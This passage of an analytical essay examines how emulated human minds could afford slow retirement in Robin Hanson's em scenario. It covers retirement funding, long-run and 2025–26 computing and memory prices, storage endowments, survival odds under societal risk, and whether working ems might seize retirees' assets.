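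Employers have weaker reasons to pay. In the comments on Caplan's post, a reader named George asked why anyone would spend money to keep running an em that was no longer productive. Hanson replied only to another part of the comment, saying that ems cost money to run even if nobody pays them a wage. An employer might offer retirement to attract better workers, but it could just as well pay them more and let them choose how to spend it.

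An owner gains little by promising retirement to ems who can't refuse work, even if threats of pain wouldn't motivate them well. Caplan asks why owners wouldn't use threats of pain or sudden death rather than promises of comfort. Hanson argues that pain probably doesn't work well in skilled jobs, since modern employers rarely use it. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if an employer tried it, and that forced labor under Stalin and Hitler used pain freely. Hanson also expects low wages to leave little profit in owning slaves, so owners would have little money to pay for retirement.

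### Charities and taxes

A reviewer of Hanson's book on the website Hardcover asked whether a charity could afford to collect spurs and run them as micro-ems or slower. If the economy doubles every month, it probably could, because taking in every hour-long spur as a micro-em would cost about 0.1 percent of what the economy spends on running working ems. If the economy doubles every 15 years, the cost would be 19 percent, and the charity would have to run the spurs more slowly or turn most of them away. At either growth rate, running them all as milli-ems would cost more than running the entire workforce.

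Some humans would be rich enough to donate. Hanson expects most humans to live comfortably on their investments in the em economy, and Caplan says they would be "fabulously wealthy". A thousandth of the workforce's running costs might be a small part of their income. However, a retirement charity would give everyone else less reason to pay. A clan that had been funding its own retirees could send them to the charity instead, and ems who had hesitated to make short-lived copies might make more of them.

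A tax would address undercutting. If everyone who made a copy had to pay a fee into a retirement fund, a clan willing to end its spurs would save nothing by doing so. Few employers would go to much trouble to avoid the fee if it were only the price of a micro-em's retirement, but if it doubled the cost of an hour's work, they would have a strong reason to move the work to a city that did not charge it. In 1994, Hanson proposed taxing uploads as a better way to help humans than delaying or segregating uploads. A tax to fund retirement would benefit retired copies instead, and would have fewer obvious supporters.

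The government could skip the fund and pay retirees' rent directly from each month's taxes. In the long run, this costs the same as a fund if the fund's returns equal growth, and more if they exceed it. Without a fund, retirees would also depend on every later government continuing to pay.

Working ems would decide whether to introduce such a tax, and Hanson sees little pressure for redistribution among them. He notes that people have historically wanted mostly to redistribute between families within a nation, and that this kind of inequality is low among ems. But retirees might have some political power. Hanson thinks that em democracies could weight votes by speed, so that a million milli-ems had the same voting power as one kilo-em. If every hour-long spur retired as a milli-em in a monthly doubling economy, retirees would narrowly outvote the workers. If they retired as micro-ems instead,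 they would have about a thousandth of the votes.

### When rents outrun savings

Whoever pays, the fund can be too small if rents rise, but Hanson's scenario offers some protection against this. When another reader of Caplan's post asked what the ems were producing, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what people need to subsist. For ems, this includes computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. Retirees need the same things, so most of the economy's growth goes into supplying what they rent. Workers' demand also grows, but as long as factories keep up, there is no particular reason for rents to rise.

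Factories can't make more land, though, so land rents could rise faster than the rest of a retiree's bill, and the retiree would then need a larger fund. Suppose land makes up 10 percent of the bill and savings double every month. If land rents double every two months, the retiree needs 10 percent more money than it would with constant rents. If they double every 32 days, it needs almost three times as much as with constant rents.

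Rents could outpace savings for a while, but investors are unlikely to expect this to go on forever. If they did, they would value a plot of land at more than any finite price, because each future year's rent would be worth at least as much today as the previous year's. They would sell other assets to buy land until returns on those assets rose above the growth of rents. Returns could still exceed rent growth by only a little, and a fund that seemed large enough at the start could fall behind if investors guessed wrong.

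A retiree whose fund is falling behind can slow down further. For example, if rents double every month relative to its fund, it can halve its speed every month. Hanson's *The Ghosts Of Em* describes this gradual descent. With the middle estimate of base speed, a milli-em could do this about 23 times before memory became half of its bill. That would take almost two years, about as long as Hanson expects the em era to last, but the retiree would experience only about one more hour. After that, slowing down would save little, and the retiree would have to find more money, stop running or end.

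A retiree that owns the machine it runs on avoids much of this risk, because it doesn't have to pay more when rents go up. In a competitive market, the price of a machine reflects the rent its owner could collect, so buying a share of one and setting aside money for replacements should cost about as much as the fund.

Owning the hardware protects a retiree only partly, because the retiree still needs energy, cooling and space. If energy and cooling cost about as much as the hardware, as Hanson expects, owning the hardware would cover roughly half of the bill. It would cover more in a data center like today's, where energy makes up 5 to 10 percent of costs, according to Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*.

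Hardware also wears out. In an economy that doubles every month, a machine's output a year from now is worth very little today, so manufacturers have little reason to make machines last, and Hanson expects capital to become less durable. A retiree that owned its hardware would have to replace it often, at the current price.

A long lease at a fixed rent shifts this problem to the landlord, and it can cover energy and space too. A clan could offer such leases to its own retired members, since it would probably own hardware anyway. But the landlord has to honor the lease for a very long time. A ten-year lease would last 10,000 subjective years for a kilo-em landlord.

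### After technical progress stops

While computers are improving, a retiree can cope with higher electricity prices because each step of its thinking uses less electricity. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that this improvement will stop, perhaps in about 30 years, because chipmakers have already tried so many of the possible designs and materials. According to the blog, computing should then become very cheap. Chips would no longer go out of date, so owners could use them for decades, and manufacturers everywhere would learn to make the best ones.

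This would make hardware a better investment for a retiree and a smaller part of its bill, while energy, land and cooling would become a larger part. If the em population kept growing, demand for all three would grow too, and better chips would no longer offset any rise in the prices of energy, land and cooling. In Hanson's em cities, pipes that bring in iced water and carry away heat already take up about half of the volume.

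Returns on savings would probably fall as well. Hanson argues that growth must eventually become extremely slow because the supplies of matter and undiscovered useful designs are limited. If savings earned only 0.1 percent a year and rents stayed constant, a new milli-em would need savings equal to 1,000 years of its running costs, or as much as it costs to run a working em for a subjective year. That is still easy to afford after a long career, but it is almost 9,000 times the cost of an hour-long spur. If rents rose by 0.05 percent a year, the sum would double.

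Retirees can move to wherever energy and land are cheapest. Hanson estimates that kilo-ems need to be within 15 kilometers of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays, which keeps them in crowded cities. Milli-ems are a million times slower, so by the same reasoning they could be 15 million kilometers apart, about 40 times the distance to the Moon. They could live anywhere on Earth, or even in space, but Splitting Infinity estimates that launch costs would have to fall from about $3,000 to $35 per kilogram before the extra sunlight in space made up for them.

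## What the record of computing and storage prices shows

Slow retirement gets cheaper if hardware does, and the 2015 estimate of base speed applies to the em era only if computing and memory prices fall at about the same rate. Both assumptions extrapolate from the price history of ordinary computers. That history supported them fairly well until about 2010. Since then memory prices have fallen more slowly, and from late 2025 they rose several-fold.

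### Seventy years of falling prices

*Technologies for Processors and Memory*, a University of North Dakota course page, compares computers by performance per unit of cost, with a vacuum-tube machine of 1951 set at 1. On this scale, the integrated circuits of 1975 score 900 and the chips of 2020 score 500 billion. From 1951 to 2020, the same computation became about 32 percent cheaper per year on average.

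Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, plotted 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997 and found that computing power per dollar rose a thousandfold every 20 years at the start of that period and every 10 years by the end. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* gives Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, in which simple instructions per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years and arithmetic operations per dollar rose tenfold every 7.7 years.

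The price record for working memory, or DRAM, is equally long. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* uses prices collected by John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, and adjusts them for inflation. The price per gigabyte fell by about 36 percent a year between 1957 and 2018.

Disk storage came later, but its price fell almost as fast. IBM's first disk drive, in 1956, cost roughly $10,000 per megabyte, and by 2015 disk storage cost about $30 per terabyte.

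| Hardware | Period | Average price fall per year | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, general performance | 1951–2020 | 32% | 5.9 years |
| Computing, simple instructions | Up to the 2000s | 34% | 5.6 years |
| Computing, arithmetic | Up to the 2000s | 26% | 7.7 years |
| DRAM | 1957–2018 | 36% | 5.1 years |
| DRAM | From 2010 | 12–15% | 14–18.5 years |
| Disk | 1956–2015 | 28% | 7 years |

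The table omits flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, because there is too little price data to calculate a long-run rate. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which extends McCallum's data to the present, has monthly flash prices only from 2016 and only four approximate figures for earlier years.

Averages over several decades can hide a slowdown near the end. The North Dakota figures skip from 1995 to 2020, so they would look the same if most of the progress had come before 2010. The computer scientist John Hennessy argued in 2019 that progress had slowed. According to his *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, processors had improved by a factor of 1.4 a year for more than 40 years, but engineers were running out of ways to keep this up. Shrinking transistors no longer saved as much energy as it once had, and the cost of each transistor was falling more slowly still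 because chip factories had become so expensive.

The slowdown in price declines is clearest in DRAM. If prices fell 36 percent a year, a retiree's memory bill would fall by 99 percent in about ten years, compared with 28 years if they fell 15 percent a year.

Progress in disk storage was interrupted more suddenly. *Trends in Computing* (2011), a University of British Columbia page, shows disk capacity per dollar growing exponentially until late 2011, when floods in Thailand caused production shortages. The page's fitted trend then shows capacity per dollar halving about every seven years. The fit covers too few months to be a good forecast, but anyone who had to replace a disk that winter had to pay the higher price.

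### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

The recent rise in memory prices is much larger. TrendForce, a market research firm, expected the contract prices that big customers pay for ordinary DRAM to rise by 45 to 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). In February, TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised its forecast for the first quarter from 55–60 percent to 90–95 percent.

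Prices kept rising after that, though more slowly. Press estimates in Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) put the increases at about 80 percent in the second quarter, 40 percent in the third and 20 percent in the fourth. TrendForce forecast smaller increases for the last two quarters, with 13 to 18 percent in the third, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026), and 10 to 15 percent in the fourth, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). If these figures are right, DRAM contract prices were between six and nine times as high at the end of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025.

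Ordinary buyers saw a similar increase. The blog post *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026) records the purchase of 32 gigabytes for $86 in September 2025. The same kit cost $370 the following March, an increase from $2.69 to about $11.60 per gigabyte in six months.

How many years of progress this erased depends on the measure. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire calculated that prices had returned to 2007 levels, as TechSpot reported, and called the rise a "historical anomaly". In vga1's forum thread *Historical memory prices 1960-2026*, some readers of the Stanford data thought prices were back to 2010 levels, and others said 2018. Part of the difference comes from inflation and part from the data, which track the cheapest listing each month. One reader noticed that some recent listings were for an old type of memory, including a single two-gigabyte stick, so the chart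 may understate what a buyer of modern memory pays.

The main cause is demand for AI hardware. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will rise from 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027. It also forecasts that total capital spending will grow by half in 2027. These figures imply that spending on memory will more than double while spending on everything else falls by about 9 percent.

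Flash has become more expensive too. TrendForce forecast that prices would rise 55 to 60 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 15 to 20 percent in the fourth. AI companies also buy high-bandwidth memory, a faster kind of DRAM made by stacking chips. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 price for the newest generation of this memory that works out to $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Slow ems could probably use cheaper memory, but they would still compete for the same factories.

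The research firms TrendForce and Counterpoint do not expect memory prices to fall back quickly to their 2025 level. For 2027, TrendForce forecasts smaller price increases for ordinary DRAM each quarter, adding up to between 8 and 31 percent over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of that year.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid $2.74 an hour in mid-October to rent an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Smaller cloud companies were advertising a median price of $3.53, so buyers who rely on list prices would overestimate the cost of processing by more than a quarter.

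An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That much computing cost about $70 an hour in AI Impacts' 2015 figures, so the price has fallen by a factor of 25, or about 25 percent a year. However, most of that improvement comes from using less precise numbers, and nobody knows how much precision an emulation needs. With the 32-bit numbers common in scientific work, an H100 is about 15 times slower, and the price of computing has fallen by less than half since 2015.

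Electricity is a smaller part of the bill, but it may limit how many chips can run. In June, the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) listed grid connections, transformers and memory among the bottlenecks, with delays measured in years. Its November outlook found that power production and distribution were barely keeping up with data centers, as Morales reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). By Splitting Infinity's figures, doubling the price of electricity would raise a data center's total costs by at most a tenth. A shortage of grid connections could raise rents much more, by keeping new chips from competing with the old ones.

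### Whether computing and memory get cheaper together

A reader of Hanson's post about slow ems doubted AI Impacts' assumption that the ratio between computing and memory prices would stay stable. He had plotted the processing and memory in real machines, and said the ratio of processing to memory had been dropping steadily. If memory kept getting cheaper relative to processing, base speed would keep falling, and the slowest ems would be slower than Hanson expected.

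Hanson replied that the graph showed working memory rather than disk, and that the ratio looked fairly constant to him over sixty years. He said the price of processing had fallen faster than the price of memory in the twenty years before that, which would have raised base speed. He thought these changes made a future base speed harder to estimate but did not undermine the idea.

The amounts of memory and processing in real machines are indirect evidence, because manufacturers choose them to suit the software of the day as well as the prices. The price series are more direct evidence, though the result depends on how one measures processing. Over the long run, memory per dollar grew by about 56 percent a year and simple instructions per dollar by 51 percent. At those rates, the ratio between them would shift by a factor of about six over fifty years, which is small next to Hanson's range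 for base speed. Arithmetic per dollar grew by only 35 percent a year, which would shift the ratio by a factor of about 1,600 over the same period. The price series therefore fit the reader's data better if processing is measured in arithmetic, as in Hanson's calculation, and fit Hanson's reading better if it is measured in simple instructions.

Neither describes the years since 2010. DRAM prices fell by only 12 to 15 percent a year over the following decade, while arithmetic became about 25 percent cheaper a year between 2015 and 2026, at least with 16-bit numbers. These rates would raise base speed three- to fivefold per decade, and the shortage then raised it several-fold more. The trend is now the opposite of what the reader expected, and it is less favorable for retirees because they cannot reduce their memory costs by slowing down.

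### Base speed at 2026 prices

The table below repeats the 2015 calculation with newer prices. It uses the $2.74 rental price for an H100 and a DRAM price of $12 per gigabyte, close to the retail price in March 2026. It keeps the 2015 disk price of $30 per terabyte, assuming the shortage has canceled out any later gains. Both kinds of memory last five years. The low, middle and high cases combine three estimates of the brain's memory with the three levels of detail from the 2008 workshop.

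| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 10 terabytes | 100 terabytes | 1,000 terabytes |
| Computing at human speed (FLOPS) | 10¹⁸ | 10²² | 10²⁵ |
| Storage on disk, per year | $60 | $600 | $6,000 |
| Storage in DRAM, per year | $24,000 | $240,000 | $2.4 million |
| Computing at human speed, per year | $24 million | $240 billion | $240 trillion |
| Computing at 1/1,000 speed, per year | $24,000 | $240 million | $240 billion |
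| Base speed with disk | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Base speed with DRAM | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |

The full cost of a running em is the sum of one computing row and one storage row. In the low case, a milli-em that runs in bursts from disk costs about $24,060 a year, plus the cost of loading and saving. One that stays in DRAM costs $48,000, half of it for memory. In the high case, an em at human speed would cost about twice the world's yearly economic output.

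For the same brain and disk price, base speed is 25 times higher than in 2015 because computing is 25 times cheaper. If the calculation uses 32-bit numbers, base speed has hardly changed. Either change is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain, which still spans many powers of ten.

The gap between DRAM and disk prices has changed more. At these prices DRAM costs 400 times as much per byte as disk, so running in bursts has become more attractive. A slow em has this problem because it needs too few chips to hold its mind in their built-in memory. In the low case, an em at human speed needs 1,000 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each and could together hold its mind eight times over. A milli-em needs only one H100, and its mind is 125 times too big for that chip's memory.

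Even an em that never paused might not need all its memory in DRAM. In 1985, a report for the computer maker Tandem concluded that data belonged in working memory if a program used it at least every five minutes. A software engineer redid the calculation 35 years later, and Slashdot's *Memory vs. Disk vs. CPU* gives the new threshold as ten times a second. A neuron that takes 20 milliseconds to react takes 20 seconds in a milli-em. If the program needed each neuron's state only once every 20 seconds, the state would belong in DRAM by the old rule but in storage by the new one. The case for storage would be weaker if the model updated each neuron many times during a single reaction, and constant rewriting could wear out the drives.

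If the brain needs much less computing than the workshop thought, storing a slow em would cost more than running it. At 10¹⁵ FLOPS, the lowest figure in the 2008 roadmap, computing would cost $24,000 a year for an em at human speed and $24 for a milli-em. Storing 10 terabytes on disk would add $60. Most people in rich countries could pay for this retirement today, but slowing the em much further would save little.

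In the middle case, a milli-em would cost $240 million a year. If computing kept getting 25 percent cheaper each year, that would fall to $1,000 in about 43 years. At 5 percent a year, roughly the rate for 32-bit arithmetic, it would take about 250 years.

Those dates matter less than they seem to, because ems would not replace human workers until they were affordable to run. Suppose that happens when an em at human speed costs $100,000 a year. A milli-em would then need at most $100 of computing a year, however long it took to reach that point. The cost of storing its mind would depend on how far storage prices had fallen by then. If disk prices never fell again, storing a 100-terabyte mind would still cost $600 a year, and base speed would be about 1/170 of human speed. If disk prices fell by 15 percent a year while computing prices fell by 25 percent, storage would cost about 15 cents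 a year.

Even in the first case, the milli-em would cost only about $700 a year, compared with $100 million for a kilo-em. Retirement would therefore be cheap relative to work even if storage prices fell more slowly than computing prices, but a retiree could keep cutting its costs by slowing down only if storage prices kept pace.

### Paying once to store data forever

Some archives already face a simpler version of a retiree's problem. They have to keep data for as long as possible, but the researchers who deposit it usually have grants that last only a few years. In 2010, Serge Goldstein and Mark Ratliff of Princeton University proposed that the university's DataSpace archive charge researchers once and store their data indefinitely.

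This can work because each replacement disk costs less than the one before it. If the first disk costs I, prices fall by a fraction D each year and the archive replaces its disks every R years, the total cost is

I + I(1 − D)^R + I(1 − D)^2R + …

Although the series never ends, its sum is finite:

T = I / (1 − (1 − D)^R)

If prices fall by 20 percent a year and disks last four years, the second disk costs 41 percent as much as the first and the third costs 17 percent. Together, all the disks an archive will ever buy cost about 1.7 times as much as the first, so an archive that charged twice the price of the first disk would have some money left for mistakes.

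DataSpace's formula assumes that unspent money earns nothing. The last column of the next table adds a 2 percent annual return above inflation, which brings the calculation closer to the lump sum for a retiree.

| Price fall per year | Total cost without interest | Total cost with 2% return |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 12% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 5.4 | 4.0 |
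| 0% | No finite sum | 13.1 |

When prices fall quickly, misjudging the rate does an archive little harm. If they fall 20 percent a year instead of 36 percent, the total cost rises by less than half. But an archive that expects a fall of 12 percent a year and gets 5 percent needs more than twice as much money if it earns no interest.

David Rosenthal, an engineer who worked on digital preservation at Stanford, found the same pattern with a more detailed model. In *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (2012), he and his colleagues simulated many paths of interest rates and storage prices to estimate the endowment needed to keep data stored. The endowment was small and fairly predictable when disk prices fell quickly, but larger and much harder to estimate when they fell slowly, as they did after the Thai floods. An em that retired with a fund based on the earlier, faster decline could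 run short even if prices never rose.

A sudden price rise is also dangerous if the fund has to buy while prices are high. Suppose a fund buys working memory on the assumption that prices fall by 15 percent a year. It starts with 2.1 times the cost of the first purchase, has 1.1 times that cost left afterward, and expects to pay about 0.5 times that cost for the replacement four years later. If memory then costs 4.3 times what the fund expected, the same multiple by which the price of the blogger's kit rose in six months, the replacement costs 2.2 times as much as the first purchase, and the fund can buy less than half of it. If the same rise comes and goes while the old memory still works, the fund loses nothing.

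Retirees have more ways to adapt to high prices than ordinary data does. An em can move from DRAM to disk, run in shorter bursts or stop until prices fall. It can also agree on prices in advance, as large customers already do. According to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half of DRAM purchases. A retirement fund could also own shares in memory makers. Their revenue rose 24.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the same report, so the fund might have gained from the shortage that raised its costs.

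DataSpace is still a limited precedent. Disks are only part of an archive's costs, since somebody also has to check the data, repair it and move it to new formats. The proposal is also only 16 years old, so an archive that had followed it from the start would have replaced its disks just a few times.

### From computer prices to an em economy

The price series measure progress in calendar years, and it is unclear how to convert them for an economy that doubles every month. Between 1957 and 2018, the world economy doubled about four times and DRAM became about a trillion times cheaper, or about a thousand times cheaper per doubling. If progress depends on how much the economy produces and invests, DRAM could become a thousand times cheaper every month of the em era. If progress instead depends on how long it takes to build factories and run experiments, prices might barely change before the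 era ends.

A fund large enough for constant rents would be enough in either case, but the 2026 shortage suggests that rents could rise in the first months. AI companies wanted far more memory than factories could make, and they could outbid people buying computers for themselves. The first profitable ems would create the same kind of demand, probably on a larger scale, and their employers could outbid retirees. Factories would eventually catch up, but if new capacity took as long to build as it does now, the whole em era could pass first. Hanson's 3D printer argument implies that building it would take much less time, but this can't be tested against the record of ordinary computer prices, which includes no period of such fast construction.

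Mass retirement would also raise demand for memory relative to processing, because a slow em needs as much memory as a fast one. If most spurs retired, retirees would own or rent nearly all the memory in the economy. Manufacturers might then design very cheap memory for slow minds, which would lower base speed, or run into limits on materials and factory space, which would raise it.

Progress also faces physical limits, and a trend line doesn't show where they are. The blog Splitting Infinity points out that the transistors in today's "2 nanometer" chips are closer to 45 nanometers across, and that each extra layer in a stack of high-bandwidth memory costs more than the last. If the blog is right that progress will end within a few decades, it could end before the first em needs to retire.

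## How long a slow retiree is likely to survive

A retirement fund can pay to keep a slow retiree running only while banks, courts and power stations still exist. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that the retiree's subjective lifespan depends mainly on how stable the em civilization is, because a collapse or a big revolution could kill the retiree. Such events happen in calendar time, so a slow mind experiences very little between them.

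### Why the em era might be short

Hanson estimates that the era of emulated minds will last a year or two, based on the three eras before it. By his count, the economy doubled seven to ten times in each, although a doubling took about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industrial societies. If the next economy doubles every few weeks or months, it will have doubled ten times within a year or two. If the pattern continues, an even faster economy could then replace it, perhaps one that doubles in hours.

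He also suggests why an era might end after a certain amount of growth rather than a certain number of years. Each new era may depend on a faster way of spreading innovations, which becomes possible only when the economy reaches some minimum size. Farming, for example, may have needed a dense enough food supply, and industry a detailed enough division of labor.

Hanson calls these "clearly fantastic predictions" from a few data points that nobody understands well. Only two of the three eras have finished, and the estimate depends on the growth rate, which is disputed. Ten doublings would take ten months if the economy doubled every month, but 75 years if it doubled every seven and a half years, and even that rate would amaze Caplan. Slower growth makes retirement more expensive, but it also gives retirees more time if Hanson's pattern holds.

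Retirees might survive the end of the em era. Hanson told MIT IDE that he did not know what would come next, but that humans and em retirees "will care greatly" about it. But a disaster could kill retirees before the era ends. Hanson expects poverty to make ems more warlike and age to make them less so, and he thinks big cities will lead to fewer small wars but more big ones. That change would be bad for retirees, because keeping an archive copy in another city can protect them from a small war but not from one that reaches every city.

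Each extra archived copy also has to be guarded against theft. Most ems in Hanson's scenario fear that someone will steal a copy of their mind and enslave or torture it. The guards would have to keep up with thieves who have a thousand subjective years to work on stealing a copy in every calendar year.

Hanson also expects em buildings to be built quickly, wear out sooner than today's and resist earthquakes less well. This makes sense for owners who care mostly about the next few months. A retiree who plans to stay for decades would have to pay for a sturdier building or accept the risk.

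### Subjective life and yearly risk

A simple model shows how much speed matters. Suppose that destruction is equally likely at any moment, at a rate of h per calendar year. The chance of surviving for t years is then e^(−h·t), and the average survival time is 1/h years. A retiree running at s times human speed lives s subjective years in each calendar year, so its expected subjective life is

s/h

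If h is 0.5, the retiree can expect two calendar years. The table compares this with lower risks.

| Speed (human = 1) | h = 0.5 (2 years expected) | h = 0.1 (10 years) | h = 0.01 (100 years) | h = 0.001 (1,000 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 1/1,000 | 17.5 hours | 3.7 days | 37 days | 1 year |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 53 minutes | 9 hours |
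| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.006 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 3 seconds |

Hanson gives the same figure for a micro-em, which he says would experience only about one subjective minute of a two-year em era. A human would experience a million times as much over those two years.

These are averages, and most retirees would not survive that long. At the highest risk in the table, a retiree has an even chance of being destroyed within 1.4 years, or 12 subjective hours for a milli-em. A collapse would also kill most retirees at the same time, so they could not protect themselves by insuring one another.

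A milli-em can expect to live one subjective year only if its society lasts about 1,000 calendar years. In that time, kilo-ems would live through a million subjective years, about 100 times as long as humans have farmed. The risk to the milli-em depends on the source of the danger. Earthquakes would be no more frequent in a society of fast ems, but the working ems could fit a thousand years' worth of danger from politics, war or new inventions into each calendar year.

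Grace wrote for AI Impacts that at the slowest speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying". This is close to literally true at the middle estimate of base speed, where the retiree would experience less than a third of the time a single neuron takes to react in two calendar years. An archive copy would miss almost nothing by comparison and cost about half as much. The remark fits a milli-em less well, since it would experience 17.5 hours over the same two years, the length of a long waking day.

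The risk might also change over time. Hanson argues that growth and change must eventually slow down, so a retiree that survived the turbulent years might reach a very long period of calm. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of reaching a society where h is only 1 in 10,000. That chance alone adds 1,000 calendar years to its expected survival, or one subjective year for a milli-em. In the other nine cases out of ten, the milli-em would live only until the collapse. The average therefore depends almost entirely on an unlikely outcome whose probability nobody knows how to estimate.

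Whether a high risk of destruction is a reason to spend the retirement fund at once depends on how fast savings grow. When savings double monthly and rents stay constant, the fund that keeps a milli-em running indefinitely would buy only 1.05 subjective hours if the em spent it immediately. By running slowly, the em can expect 17.5 subjective hours even at the highest risk in the table.

More generally, running slowly multiplies expected life by i/h, where i is the yearly rate of return on savings and h is the yearly risk of death. If savings double monthly, i is about 8.3, and slow running multiplies expected life by about 17. If they double every 15 years, i is only about 0.046, and slow running shortens expected life. At the same risk, a milli-em would still expect 17.5 subjective hours, but its much larger fund could have bought 190 hours at the start.

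If eras last about ten doublings, however, slower growth would mean lower risk. The expected calendar life would be ten doubling times, and slow running would have about a sevenfold advantage at any growth rate.

### Slow minds in a fast society

Retirees would have little influence over how long their society lasted or how it treated them. Hanson expects ems to see slow speeds as low status, because faster ems are more often bosses, own more and hear the news first, while retirees have lost the competition for jobs. Slow ems also seem closer to death, since they have less subjective time before the next upheaval. A few might still earn respect for taking a long view, and other ems might trust them to manage long-term investments.

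*The Ghosts Of Em* compares slow retirees to the ghosts in stories, which have little effect on the physical world, stay near their old haunts and remain obsessed with old issues. Slow retirees are likewise set in their ways, slow to speak and bad at coordinating with others, though they may spend much of their time watching and judging the workers. Hanson concludes that they make poor allies and sometimes hurt those who deal with them, so it is usually wise to ignore them. Being ignored might spare a retiree some trouble, but few workers would then notice if something happened to it.

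A retiree could not respond to most threats in time, so somebody else has to watch for them. If a human takes a quarter of a second to react to an alarm, a milli-em takes about four minutes, during which a kilo-em lives through almost three days. If the milli-em spends a subjective hour reading about a proposed law, six weeks pass outside and the kilo-ems live through 114 years.

A clan could speed up its retirees in an emergency, but their funds might not cover it. With monthly doubling, one subjective hour at working speed would use up about 95 percent of a milli-em's fund, and three minutes would cost about 5 percent. A micro-em's whole fund would pay for less than four seconds.

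Voting would not help much either. Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly, partly because a clan could cheaply win elections by making slow copies. Weighting votes by speed removes this advantage but leaves each retiree with almost no say.

Even if there were enough retirees to form a large voting bloc, they would struggle to use it. In a campaign lasting one calendar week, kilo-ems would have 19 subjective years to argue, while milli-ems would have ten minutes to follow the debate. Retirees would probably have to let their clans vote on their behalf, and the clans' working members might want something different.

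### Whether workers would seize retirees' property

Retirees who can't defend themselves need other ems to have reasons to leave them alone. In *Retiring Humans*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a talk he gave to about 70 retired people. Many of them thought that only empathy stops the rest of society from killing retirees and taking their property. Hanson thought they were overlooking economic reasons.

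Hanson had explained these reasons in 1994 with an example about height. If short people killed all the tall people tonight, blond people might be next, and nobody could say where the killing would stop. Short people also have tall friends. In the book he applies this to retirement, arguing that killing today's retirees and taking their assets would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that everyone else relies on. If working ems use the same systems as retirees, they have a selfish reason to protect those systems.

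Hanson uses the argument mainly to suggest that ems might spare humans, but it works better for retired ems. A commenter on the blog post objected that robots could easily coordinate against humans because it is obvious who is human. Hanson concedes in the book that ems don't expect to become human, but most career ems do expect to retire. A kilo-em with a century-long career will retire within about five weeks. If it helps to seize retirement funds, it puts its own at risk, though ems that plan to end instead of retiring have less to lose.

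In other ways, slow retirement weakens the argument. The 1994 essay also points out that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so it recommends integrating uploads into ordinary society. Slow retirees would run at a different speed from workers, often in a different location, and workers would not normally see them in shared virtual spaces. Friendships between retirees and workers would not last long either, because when a whole team retires, its slightly younger colleagues follow within weeks, and soon nobody still at work remembers it.

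A government could also take retirees' money without abolishing property rights. It could tax idle minds, for example, or replace running retirees with archive copies and promise to restart them later. Workers might not see such measures as a threat to their own savings, and a milli-em might find out only after the money was gone.

The temptation to seize retirees' hardware would depend on how much they use. If all hour-long spurs retire as milli-ems in an economy that doubles monthly, seizing their hardware would roughly double what the workers have, the same gain as a month of growth. If the spurs retire as micro-ems, the gain is worth about an hour of growth, which is too little to justify a constitutional crisis. If the economy instead doubled every 15 years, milli-em retirees would use more than eight times as much hardware as the workers after a year, so there would be far more to gain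 from taking it.

Caplan objects in his Econlib critique that a small risk per generation becomes a large one per calendar year. He supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of taking everything humans own, and calculates that this is about 40 percent per human year. That nearly matches the first column of the table above, where h is 0.5. The calculation applies equally to slow ems.

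However, Caplan's figure implies about 100 generations a year. A kilo-em lives through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, so each generation would last only ten. The yearly risk would be 18 percent with 25-year generations, and 5 percent if a generation lasted a whole century-long career. At 5 percent, a milli-em could expect about a week of subjective life instead of 17.5 hours. The 0.5 percent is itself a guess, and the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same no matter how many earlier generations have respected the rules.

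Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered "a reasonable hope" rather than told people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the em era. Caplan replied again in Econlib (2016), asking what was wrong with his calculation and saying it implied that humans would probably be wiped out a year into the era. That slightly overstates his result, which gives a 40 percent chance after one year and 63 percent after two. Caplan doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks people would select ems for docility.

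### Promises to care for the dead

Nobody has kept a slow em running. The closest example is cryonics, in which organizations freeze people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them, and promise to look after them for as long as necessary. Like a slow retiree, a frozen person needs somebody to pay the bills and maintain the equipment for a very long time.

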